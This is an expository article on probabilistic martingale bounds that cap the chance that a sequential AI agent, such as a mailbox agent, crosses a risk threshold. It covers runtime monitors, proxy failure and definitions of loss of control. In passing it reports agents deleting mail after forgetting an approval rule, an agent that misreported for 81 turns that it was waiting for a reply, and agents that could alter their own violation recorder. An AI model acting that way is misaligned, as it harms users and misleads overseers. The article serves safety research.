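# Probabilistic bounds on the chance that a sequential AI system exceeds a risk threshold

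## What is being bounded, and the probability needed to follow it

A sequential AI system takes many actions in a row, and each can depend on everything that came before it. Examples include language-model agents that read mail, run code and edit files for hours, and learned controllers that steer robots. Risk can build up across a run even when each action looks acceptable. Probabilistic bounds on sequential risk put an upper limit on the chance that the accumulated risk ever reaches a threshold the operator set beforehand. Most of the mathematics comes from martingale theory, which probabilists began to develop in the 1930s, partly to prove that no betting system beats a fair game.

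Screening actions one at a time can miss harm that depends on the rest of the trajectory. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter that examines an agent's actions before they run, distinguishes immediately dangerous actions from those that look harmless in isolation but contribute to a harmful outcome through the trajectory around them. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies, but when the user resumes the cleaning many harmless exchanges later without repeating the rule, it starts deleting. Shen, Zhang and colleagues tested matched versions of 103 scenarios of this general kind, none of which involved an attack on the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in 11.5% of the matched pairs the agent followed the rule when the current request stated it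 but broke it when the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation.

That figure is a rate per task. Suppose a similar agent manages a company's mailbox for a month and takes 5,000 actions. The *risk process* $R_t$ is the quantity tracked over time, here the number of messages the agent has deleted without approval after $t$ actions. The *threshold* $b$ is the value $R_t$ must not reach, say 10, and a *crossing* is the event that $R_t \ge b$ at some step of the run. We want to bound the probability of a crossing. The *failure allowance* $\delta$ is the small probability of a crossing that the operator accepts in advance.

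The *history* $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything observed up to step $t$, including whatever the agent or its overseer used to choose the next action. Probabilists call the growing sequence of histories a filtration, which *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes as all the information known at time $t$. The *hazard* is the chance of harm at the next step, given the history and no harm so far.

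### From hazards to the chance of harm

Shen and colleagues use this definition of the hazard and show how it accumulates. Suppose the hazard is at least $\varepsilon$ after every harm-free history. The agent then gets through step 1 with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. Given that it did, it gets through step 2 with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and so on, so the chance of at least one harm in $n$ steps is at least

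$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With a hazard of one in ten thousand and 5,000 actions, this comes to 39%. The steps need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on the whole history before it. The same multiplication also gives an upper bound. If the hazard is at most $c$ after every harm-free history, we call $c$ a *cap*, and the chance of any harm in $n$ actions is at most $1-(1-c)^n$.

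Harm is certain in the long run if the lower bounds on the hazard at each step add up to infinity. A hazard that stays above zero is not enough. For example, if the hazard starts at one in four and halves at every step, the agent has about a 58% chance of continuing forever without harm.

In continuous time the product becomes an exponential. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies this to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its example, a constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year and a probability of $1-e^{-0.12}$, about 11%. The 0.01 is illustrative, not an estimate.

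The definition of a cap is demanding because the cap must hold "after every history", and averages can hide a failure. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are easy, with a hazard of 1% at each step, and 50 are hard, with a hazard of 50% at each step. The average hazard is 25.5% at the first step. Among surviving tasks, it falls to 17.4% at the second step and 11.0% at the third because the hard tasks drop out sooner, even though no task's hazard has changed. Using 11% as a cap would understate the hazard of each remaining hard task by a factor of more than four.

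Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this confusion affects a well-known measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots the chance that an agent completes a task against the time a human needs for it, and several analysts had inferred a declining hazard from the curve. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape can arise from tasks whose hazards are constant, or even rising, if the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the information the curve lacks. In METR's first release, the repeated runs for five frontier models are evidence against a declining hazard, but Zhao stresses that this result depends on assumptions the data cannot verify.

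### Drift, and the three kinds of process

The count of unapproved deletions can only go up, but many measures of lost control can also come down. We will now track the *backlog*, the number of messages the agent has wrongly deleted and nobody has yet restored. At each step the backlog may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, with probabilities that depend on the history. The *conditional expectation* of the next value is its average over those possibilities, given everything known now. The *drift* is that average minus the present value. Here is one possible run of three steps.

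| Step | Backlog now | Chance of +1 | Chance of −1 | Expected next value | Drift | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0 | rose to 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.7 | −0.3 | rose to 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.2 | fell to 5 |

At step 2 the drift was negative because a colleague was restoring messages, yet the backlog rose. The colleague had gone home by step 3, and the backlog fell even though the drift was now positive. Drift is the average change over all possible outcomes, so a single outcome can go the other way.

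A process whose drift is zero at every step, after every history, is a *martingale*. If the drift is never positive, the process is a *supermartingale*, and if it is never negative, a *submartingale*. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) writes the supermartingale condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n \mid \mathcal{F}_{n-1}] \le M_{n-1} \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1,$$

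with "=" for a martingale and "≥" for a submartingale. (The prefixes seem the wrong way round to most people at first: a supermartingale tends to go down.) The backlog in the table is none of these, since its drift takes both signs.

The count of unapproved deletions, $R_t$, is a submartingale because it never falls. If the chance of an unapproved deletion at the next step is at most $c$ after every history, including histories that already contain some, then $R_t - ct$ has drift of at most zero and is a supermartingale. Much of the theory consists of similar adjustments, which subtract or divide out an allowance to remove a risk process's upward drift.

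### Markov's inequality

The simplest bound on the chance of a large value uses only an average. If $X$ is a random quantity that is never negative and $b > 0$, Markov's inequality states that

$$P(X \ge b) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{b}.$$

The proof takes two lines. Let $\mathbf{1}\{X \ge b\}$ equal 1 when $X \ge b$ and 0 otherwise.

1. $b \cdot \mathbf{1}\{X \ge b\} \le X$ always: if $X \ge b$ the left side is $b$, and if not it is 0.
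2. Taking expectations of both sides gives $b \cdot P(X \ge b) \le \mathbb{E}[X]$, and dividing by $b$ finishes it.

Suppose the mailbox agent's chance of an unapproved deletion is at most one in ten thousand at each of its 5,000 steps, whatever has happened before. The expected number of unapproved deletions is then at most 0.5, so the chance of reaching the threshold of 10 is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. This argument also doesn't require the steps to be independent, because expectations add either way.

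Markov's inequality is often loose, and a small example from *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A process starts at 1 and moves once, to 4 with probability 0.1, to 1 with probability 0.3 or to 0 with probability 0.6. Its expected value after the move is 0.7. For a threshold of 3, Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.7/3, about 23%, on the chance of crossing, while the true chance is 10%. The expected value is the sum of 0.3 (the threshold times the true chance), 0.1 from overshoot, because the process lands on 4 instead of 3, and 0.3 from outcomes below the threshold. Markov's inequality divides the whole 0.7 by the threshold, although only the first 0.3 reflects the chance of crossing. The bound is exact only when the process always ends at either the threshold or zero.

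### The last step and the whole path

Markov's inequality applies to a single random quantity, so for a process it gives an *endpoint bound*, which limits the chance of being over the threshold at one chosen time. The operator wants a *whole-path bound*, which limits the chance of being over it at any time in the run. For the count of unapproved deletions, an endpoint bound at the last step is also a whole-path bound, because the count never falls and so stays over the threshold once it exceeds it. The 5% above therefore covers the whole month.

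The backlog can recover after crossing a threshold, so the chance that it ever crosses can be larger than the chance that it is over the threshold at a given step. Suppose a process starts at 1, goes up or down by one with equal chance, and stays at 0 if it gets there. It reaches 2 within two steps with probability 1/2, but it is at 2 or higher after the second step with probability only 1/4. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is 1/20, while the chance that it is at 20 or higher at a fixed step shrinks towards zero for later steps. This is because the process almost surely ends at 0, so checking only the final state of a long run would miss nearly every case where it had reached 20.

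Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to whole paths by bounding the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a given level, even over an endless run. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) notes that submartingales do not in general satisfy such an inequality over an endless run. For a nonnegative submartingale over a finite run of $N$ steps, de la Peña and colleagues show that the probability of reaching $b$ is at most the expected starting value plus the expected upward drift accumulated before the crossing, all divided by $b$. For the deletion count, which starts at zero and drifts up by at most 0.5 in total, this again gives 5%.

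A bound on the whole path can sometimes be as small as a bound on a single step. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) compares two classical results for a martingale that starts at 0 and moves by at most 1 per step. Hoeffding's inequality, in its simplest form for independent steps, bounds the chance of being at $x$ or higher at step $m$ by $e^{-x^2/2m}$. Blackwell's bounds the chance of ever reaching the line $a + bt$ by $e^{-2ab}$, where $b$ is here the slope of the line. For $m = 100$ and $x = 30$, Hoeffding's bound is about 1.1%. Blackwell's bound is the same for the line that starts at 15 and rises by 0.15 per step, which passes through 30 at step 100. Because this line is below 30 at every earlier step, Blackwell's bound covers reaching 30 at any of the first 100 steps, while Hoeffding's covers only step 100.

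People who watch a running system also need the whole-path version because they choose when to look. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies check results continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample size, which substantially raises the rate of false findings. A guarantee over all times at once solves this problem. A lemma in *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) shows that the chance that a bad event ever happens is at most $\alpha$ if and only if the chance that it is happening at time $N$ is at most $\alpha$ for every random time $N$, however anyone picks it. One direction is immediate, since a bad event at time $N$ is a bad event at some time. For the other, let $N$ be the first time the event occurs.

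### A bound on the system and a bound on the test

The value $\delta$ can be an upper bound on either the probability that the system crosses the threshold or the probability that a test gives a wrong verdict. Establishing the first bound requires caps on what can happen at each step, or a model of the system and its surroundings. The second bound describes the test, so it can hold even when the system is almost certain to cross the threshold.

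In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) combine a certificate with a monitor that checks whether it still holds. A *certificate* is a function of the system's state whose drift condition implies a guarantee about the system's behaviour. Their example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and at each step moves 0.01 forward or slips back by as much. If it slips with probability 1/4, its distance from the target has a drift of −0.005, which proves that the robot arrives with probability one. But if a hill raises the chance of slipping to 3/4 at its steepest point, the drift there is +0.005 and the certificate no longer holds. The monitor is a betting test, which multiplies an imaginary stake as evidence against the certificate arrives, and it raises an alarm when the drift condition seems to have failed. With $\delta$ at 5%,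 the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm while the certificate is valid. This limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect the hill early, or at all, and they measure how well it detects real violations by experiment. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has also worked out how quickly the monitor would catch a violation that matters.

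Pre-deployment testing has the same structure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) run an agent on one task after another and compute an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The developer may stop testing once the bound falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A separate number, $\alpha$, limits the chance that the developer stops too early, when the true chance of a new kind of failure is still at least $\varepsilon$.

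Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the true chance of a new kind of failure is just under 1% per session, the verdict to stop testing is correct, but the chance of at least one new kind of failure in 1,000 independent sessions is above 99.9%. So $\alpha$ is not the chance that the deployed agent will show a new kind of failure.

If deployment resembles the tests, the two numbers combine into a bound on the probability of a new failure. Either the verdict was wrong, which has probability at most $\alpha$, or each session has a chance of failure below $\varepsilon$ until the first new failure, so the probability of a new failure within $n$ sessions is at most $\alpha + n\varepsilon$. With $\alpha$ at 2%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.05% and 100 sessions, the bound is 7%. It relies on the *transport assumption*, that failure rates measured in tests also cap those in deployment. *Clean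 Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how many failed attempts at a dangerous task certify that an agent will complete it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and states that its audit does not test this assumption. Li and colleagues can correct for a mismatch between test tasks and real ones, but only when they know how the two distributions differ.

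## Choosing the measure of risk and the threshold

The mailbox agent's deletion count can only rise, while its backlog can also fall, so they need different mathematics. An operator therefore has to choose a measure of risk before choosing an inequality. Four kinds of measure are common.

### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure is whether an irreversible event has happened, such as the agent sending the company's customer records to an outsider. The risk process is 0 until the event and 1 ever after, and the threshold is 1. This measure doesn't require comparing the severity of different harms, and, as with the deletion count, an endpoint bound covers the whole run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats irreversible loss of control this way. The drawback is that the process gives no warning, because it stays at 0 until the event happens.

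Counting violations gives the operator more data, since small breaches may happen often enough to estimate their rate, and a rising count can prompt a review before the system nears the threshold. But a count gives equal weight to deleting a newsletter and deleting a contract.

A running loss fixes this by adding up a severity score for each harm. Suppose a lost newsletter counts as 1 and a lost contract as 100. On each action, the agent loses a newsletter with probability one in a thousand and a contract with probability one in 100,000. Over 5,000 actions the expected loss is 10, and half of it comes from contracts, although the chance of losing any contract is only about 5%. A typical month's log would show a total of around 5 because it would include no lost contracts. The operator also has to justify the figure of 100, and many bounds on a running total require a cap on the largest single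 loss.

The last kind is a function of the system's state, such as the share of important decisions that people can still reverse. It can change before any harm happens, and if its drift always points in the safe direction, it can give a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the run. With a constant cap on the hazard, the bound gets worse with every action. With a cap of one in ten thousand per action, it passes 50% after about 6,900 actions. The barrier certificates that engineers use for robots and other controlled machines are state functions of this kind. The hard part is finding the function and showing that its drift condition holds after every history.

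### The 2013 exchange on self-modifying AI

A 2013 exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong was about this difficulty. It began under Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2013) post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a draft paper on AI systems that approve the construction of successors with similar goals. Yudkowsky wanted no self-modification to add a significant conditionally independent component to the total probability of catastrophic failure. A comment in the thread put the goal in nearly the same terms and gave the target as a billion successive modifications.

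If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion modifications is about 63%. Keeping that total chance to 1% would require a chance of about one in a hundred billion per modification. Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could cause catastrophic failure, and that something like mathematical proof might suit some of them, because a proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many proofs follow it.

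Someone in the thread replied that the failure probabilities could shrink. If they were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would be below 2%. A commenter asked why they would shrink. Humanity or weaker AI systems might solve some of the problems in the meantime, but the commenter thought this would take an implausible amount of help and time.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that an AI system could prove its modifications safe, or needed to. The first tool he would try was a supermartingale, in which a chance of moving towards failure is balanced by a chance of moving away from it. This can bound the probability of failure over extremely long runs even when every step is random. Wei Dai, another participant, asked which random variable he meant.

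Benja Fallenstein offered an answer but wasn't sure it was what Steinhardt meant. In Fallenstein's example, an intergalactic civilisation wants to survive forever. Let $X_t$ be the fraction of the universe's resources it controls at time $t$. This fraction is between 0 and 1, and if it ever reaches 0 it stays there. Suppose the civilisation's leader has a strategy under which $X_t$ never falls in expectation.

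1. For any later time $s$, the expected value of $X_s$ given the history is at least $X_t$.
2. $X_s$ is at most 1, and it is 0 if the civilisation has lost everything. Its expected value is therefore at most the probability that $X_s > 0$.
3. Together these give
$$P(X_s > 0 \mid \mathcal{F}_t) \ge X_t .$$
4. Because $X$ never leaves 0, being above 0 at time $s$ means it was above 0 at every earlier time. The bound is the same for every $s$, so the chance of never reaching 0 is at least $X_t$.

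For example, suppose $X$ starts at 0.9 and goes up or down by 0.1 with equal chance until it reaches 0 (ruin) or 1, where it stays. Each move has a 50% chance of being towards ruin, but the chance of ever being ruined is 10%.

For AI, the fraction of resources becomes some "quality" of the system that falls to 0 if and only if there is a catastrophe. Benja Fallenstein did not know what that quality might be, and objected that the argument mostly restates the problem, replacing "we want a positive chance of never failing" with a slightly more specific condition without explaining how to meet it.

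The objection is correct in the sense that a suitable $X$ that starts above 0 exists exactly when the system has a positive chance of never failing. If it has such a chance, let $X_t$ be the probability, given the history, that it never fails. This $X$ is a martingale between 0 and 1, and it is 0 once the system has failed. No suitable $X$ exists if every modification carries a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe regardless of the history. The condition also requires the chance of ruin at the next step to be at most $1 - X_t$, so when $X_t = 0.999$ the system may take at most a 0.1% risk. The martingale argument is useful only if somebody can find an $X$ that is easier to calculate than the survival probability, and can check its drift one step at a time.

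Steinhardt replied that rephrasing the problem can still be important because it suggests ways to approach it. (He also noted that a quantity that never falls in expectation is a submartingale. Taking 1 as failure and 0 as success turns it into a supermartingale, to which Ville's inequality applies.) He imagined a potential function that combines the risk to humanity with information about the world and about what people want. The AI system would act only in ways that didn't increase this function in expectation. It could then take a risk if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks. The expectation would be relative to a subjective probability distribution "that we have reason to believe is well-calibrated".

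A participant who seconded Wei Dai's question asked where the base statistical guarantees would come from. Tests could supply them only if the problem were i.i.d., meaning that each new case is drawn independently from the same distribution as the test cases. Otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". This seems to be the stronger objection, because Steinhardt's proposal needs an expectation that is right after every history, and an average over past tests doesn't provide one when the system or its surroundings have changed. A calibrated probability distribution would provide it, but the guarantee would then depend on the calibration, which is also hard to establish for situations nobody has seen.

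The argument over self-modification continued in another thread, which appears in *All of Benya's Comments + Replies* (Benya is another spelling of Fallenstein's first name). Steinhardt there described a program that chooses an action, predicts the resulting state of the world and calculates a number called "utility" from it. Before replacing the routine that chooses actions, the AI system would prove that from some point on the new routine always gives higher utility than the old one. He agreed that this is probably impossible for arbitrary routines, but the system could restrict itself to replacements that are easy to check. His example doesn't show how to choose which number to track, because the program already has one built in.

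### Definitions of loss of control

Recent policy work has tried to define what such a number would measure. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired outcomes. The report also describes a US Senate bill of September 2025 with a much wider definition, which includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope.

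Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) arrives at degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). The scenarios fall into three bands:

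- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and means human extinction.

The probability of loss of control can depend heavily on how the term is defined. When the mailbox agent deletes a message without approval, it behaves contrary to instruction, so the bill's definition seems to count the deletion as loss of control. On the earlier figures, the chance of such a deletion within the month is 39%. Apollo Research would class it as a deviation at most, and under the definition of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues it isn't loss of control as long as a coworker can stop the agent and restore the message.

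None of these definitions comes with a measurable scale. Apollo Research calls its taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp", and it borrows the line between deviation and bounded loss of control from the economic-damage threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closer to a measurable scale, with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indicators such as deception or self-preserving behaviour have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 3 requires several incidents in production with a consistent pattern. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

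These levels are ordered, but the distances between them have no meaning, and drift depends on those distances because it is an average. Suppose the level is 2 and will move to 1 or 3 with equal chance, so the drift is zero. If someone decides that level 3 is much worse than level 2 and scores it as 5, the drift becomes +1, although the system has not changed. An ordered scale is therefore enough to define a yes/no event, such as reaching level 4, but not enough by itself to establish that a process is a supermartingale.

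The levels also depend on what people have observed, so a level can rise because researchers looked harder. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven of their indicators have already appeared in research and in production, which would put AI as a whole beyond level 1 and make a bound on the chance of reaching that level pointless.

### Setting the threshold and the failure allowance

The threshold should be lower than the harm the operator is trying to avoid, because stopping a system takes time. Suppose the company could tolerate 50 wrongly deleted messages, the agent can delete at most one per action, and it can take up to 20 more actions after somebody notices a problem. The threshold should then be no higher than 30. If a single action can delete an entire folder, no threshold is low enough, and the company has to limit what one action can do.

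A lower threshold is easier to cross, so the bound gets weaker. Suppose people hold 95% of control, measured by an $X$ that never falls in expectation. The chance that $X$ ever falls to a level $a$ is at most

$$\frac{1 - X_0}{1 - a},$$

by Ville's inequality applied to $1 - X$. For total loss, at $a = 0$, this is 5%. For falling to half it is 10%, and for falling to 80% it is 25%. An operator who wants early warning and a small failure allowance together needs a better starting position.

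For a count, the operator can get a smaller allowance by tightening the caps. The mailbox agent's expected 0.5 unapproved deletions gave a 5% bound for a threshold of 10. To lower the Markov bound to 1%, the operator must either raise the threshold to 50 or reduce the cap on each action from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000.

The right allowance depends on the consequences of a crossing. When $\delta$ limits the false alarms of a monitor, 5% may be fine, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. For an irreversible harm, 5% is very high. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. Their 5% is a threshold for starting to act, and an acceptable allowance for the same outcome would have to be far smaller.

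The operator must also state what the allowance covers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 mailbox agents and accepts a 1% chance of a crossing for each. If every agent uses its full allowance, the company should expect about 10 crossings. It can keep the chance of any crossing in the fleet to at most 1% by allowing each agent a 1 in 100,000 chance, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Operators can divide an allowance among the steps of a single run in the same way.

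The operator should fix both numbers before the run starts. Suppose the operator raises the threshold from 10 to 12 when the count reaches 9. The bound for 12 calculated at the start, about 4%, is still true for a whole run that begins with no deletions, but this run needs only three more to reach 12. If 2,500 actions remain, Markov's inequality now gives 0.25/3, or about 8%. An operator who raises the threshold every time the count gets close will also never record a crossing, however many messages the agent deletes.

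### When a proxy stays low

Suppose the mailbox agent asks for approval before every deletion, and after a few weeks the employee who receives the requests starts approving them without reading them. The number of unapproved deletions stays at zero, so the bound on that count is still valid even though the agent can now delete anything.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A count of violations suits the active kind. In the passive kind there may be no violations to count, because nobody is enforcing the rules or because people have permitted what the system does.

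The number of incidents can also be low merely because a system has not yet caused harm. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The incident count can stay at zero throughout this state, and Apollo Research argues that developers would have to establish safety in advance because the absence of incidents doesn't establish it. A measure based on permissions and access would detect this state earlier than an incident count.

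Selection can weaken a proxy too. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) argues that self-improving agents that keep only the changes that score higher on a test can't get better than the test can detect. If developers keep whichever version of an agent has the fewest recorded violations, they favour versions that cause less harm and also versions whose harms the recorder misses. The problem is worse if the agent can change the recorder. *Understanding Trust*, Demski's later work on the problem Yudkowsky posed, argues that a system must start out with the desired safety properties and have no motive to modify or remove its safeguards.

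The gap between a proxy and real control can be written as a separate term. Let $A$ be the event that people really lose control and $B$ the event that the proxy crosses its threshold. Then

$$P(A) \le P(B) + P(A \text{ and not } B).$$

The supermartingale methods bound only the first term, $P(B)$. If $P(B)$ is at most 1% but there is a 10% chance that people lose control while the proxy stays low, the bound on real loss of control is 11%, and making $P(B)$ smaller can lower it by at most one percentage point. The second term is zero if the proxy always crosses its threshold by the time people lose control. Otherwise someone has to estimate it separately. In the mailbox example, the company could occasionally insert a deletion request that a careful reader would refuse and see whether the employee approves it.

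## Dividing an allowance for irreversible harm among the steps

To limit the chance of an irreversible harm, such as the mailbox agent sending customer records to an outsider, the operator has to divide the failure allowance $\delta$ among the agent's actions, often without knowing how many there will be.

### Hazards with a floor and hazards that fall

With a constant hazard $h$ of 1% per step, the chance of harm within $T$ steps, $1-(1-h)^T$, reaches 50% at $T = 69$. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of this kind fits METR's data on how often AI agents complete tasks. In the model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. The agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of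 success. Tasks it completes 99% of the time are only about one-seventieth as long as the half-life, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) shortens them by about another factor of ten.

Harm is also certain in the long run when the hazard varies, provided its lower bounds at each step add up to infinity. Shen and colleagues prove this by tracking the probability that no harm has happened yet. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be a lower bound on the hazard at step $k$ that holds after every harm-free history, and let $A_n$ be the event that no harm happens in the first $n$ steps.

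1. Given $A_{k-1}$, the agent gets through step $k$ with probability at most $1-\varepsilon_k$, so $P(A_k) \le (1-\varepsilon_k)\,P(A_{k-1})$.
2. Multiplying these factors together and using $1-x \le e^{-x}$ gives
$$P(A_n) \le e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_n)} .$$
3. If the floors add up to infinity, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so harm happens eventually with probability one.

With a constant floor of one in a million, the chance of harm passes 50% by about 693,000 steps and 99% by about 4.6 million. If the floor at step $k$ is instead $0.01/k$, the floors still add up to infinity, but the bound reaches 50% only after about $10^{30}$ steps.

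This result does not apply to the shrinking hazards from the LessWrong thread (0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on) because they add up to only about 1.1%. The hazards can also drop to zero if the system enters a state from which harm is impossible.

Shen and colleagues count opportunities to break a safety rule, not turns of conversation, so an agent that only chats does not accumulate this hazard. Their experiments don't establish that a real agent has a floor, because the 11.5% they measured for GPT-5.5 is an average over tasks, and a floor has to hold after every history. The experiments do show that software can lower the rate. Their defence puts the old rule back into the agent's current context and checks each proposed action before it runs. It reduced the share of long-conversation tasks completed unsafely from 12.4% to zero for GPT-5.5, and from 31.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller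 model.

### Whether agents' hazards fall by themselves

Hazards might fall without such software if agents notice and repair their own mistakes. Hamilton (2026) compares agents to large, long-lived mammals, which probably evolved better error correction because they would otherwise die of cancer before maturity. Hamilton also fitted METR's data with a curve whose hazard can rise or fall. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when it falls, and the best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord then withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

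As described earlier, Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Zhao's test uses repeated runs to compare completing a task twice with completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the hazard is constant, the two are equally likely. If the hazard falls during a task, completing it twice is less likely. In METR's first data release, completing a task twice was more likely for all five frontier models, which is evidence against falling hazards. In the second release, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence against a falling hazard disappeared for all ten frontier models.

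This dispute matters less than it seems to for a bound on total harm. Under Hamilton's curve with a shape of 0.6, making a task ten times longer multiplies the accumulated hazard by about four, so a 1% chance of failure becomes about 4% instead of nearly 10%. But the accumulated hazard still grows without limit, so failure is certain in the long run. These are also hazards of failing at a task, not of causing harm, and in the unsafe cases that Shen and colleagues count, the agent completes the task.

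The direct evidence on error recovery is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared 31 failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with 32 runs of a newer model, and found the newer model markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, typically because the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

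This sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. A language model also did the annotation, though in 59% of the runs with human labels, it placed the original error within one step of the human label.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They also describe a run in which an agent needed to contact a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. An operator who wants to limit irreversible harm therefore can't count on recovery, and has to refuse actions once the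 allowance has run out.

### The conditional union bound

Let $H_i$ be the event that action $i$ causes the harm. Before each action, the operator's software sets an allowance $a_i$, which may depend on anything in the history $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$. Two conditions must hold:

$$P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + \dots \le \delta \ \text{ in every possible run.}$$

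Then the chance that any action ever causes the harm is at most $\delta$. The proof has three steps.

1. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so $P(H_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_n) \le P(H_1) + \dots + P(H_n)$.
2. The plain probability of $H_i$ is the average of its conditional probability over all histories. This average is at most the expected allowance: $P(H_i) = \mathbb{E}[P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})] \le \mathbb{E}[a_i]$.
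3. Adding these up gives a bound of $\mathbb{E}[a_1 + \dots + a_n] \le \delta$. This is true for every $n$, so it also covers an endless run.

The actions don't have to be independent, because step 1 holds for any events and step 2 conditions on everything that has happened. The caps need to hold only after harm-free histories, since only the first harm counts.

Suppose $\delta$ is 1%. The agent's first action has an allowance of 0.4%, and the software permits a second action, with an allowance of 0.6%, only if the first has a favorable result. If that happens half the time, the expected total allowance used is 0.4% + 0.3%, so the chance of harm is at most 0.7%. The operator can enforce the 1% limit without knowing how likely a favorable result is, because the two allowances add up to 1%.

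Adding the steps' probabilities of harm only slightly overstates the total risk when the steps are independent and the sum is small. If 10,000 independent actions each carry a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the true chance of harm is 0.995% and the sum is 1%. The sum can be much too high when steps tend to fail together. Two steps that each fail 1% of the time produce at least one failure in 1.99% of runs if they are independent, but in only 1% if they always fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies this reduction in risk for agents built as a fixed chain of steps. It distinguishes the actual reduction from the smaller one that can be proved from a limited sample of complete runs. The same dependence increases risk in a system with a backup, where harm occurs only if both components fail.

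### Charging for the right to act

Some agents create other agents, called branches here, to work on parts of a task, and those can create more. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) asks when a branch should start to use up the shared allowance. Deducting from the allowance every time a branch is created is simple, but most branches only read, reason or draft, and the parent discards many of them. Wang proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which deducts from the allowance only when a branch gains authority to do something that could cause the harm.

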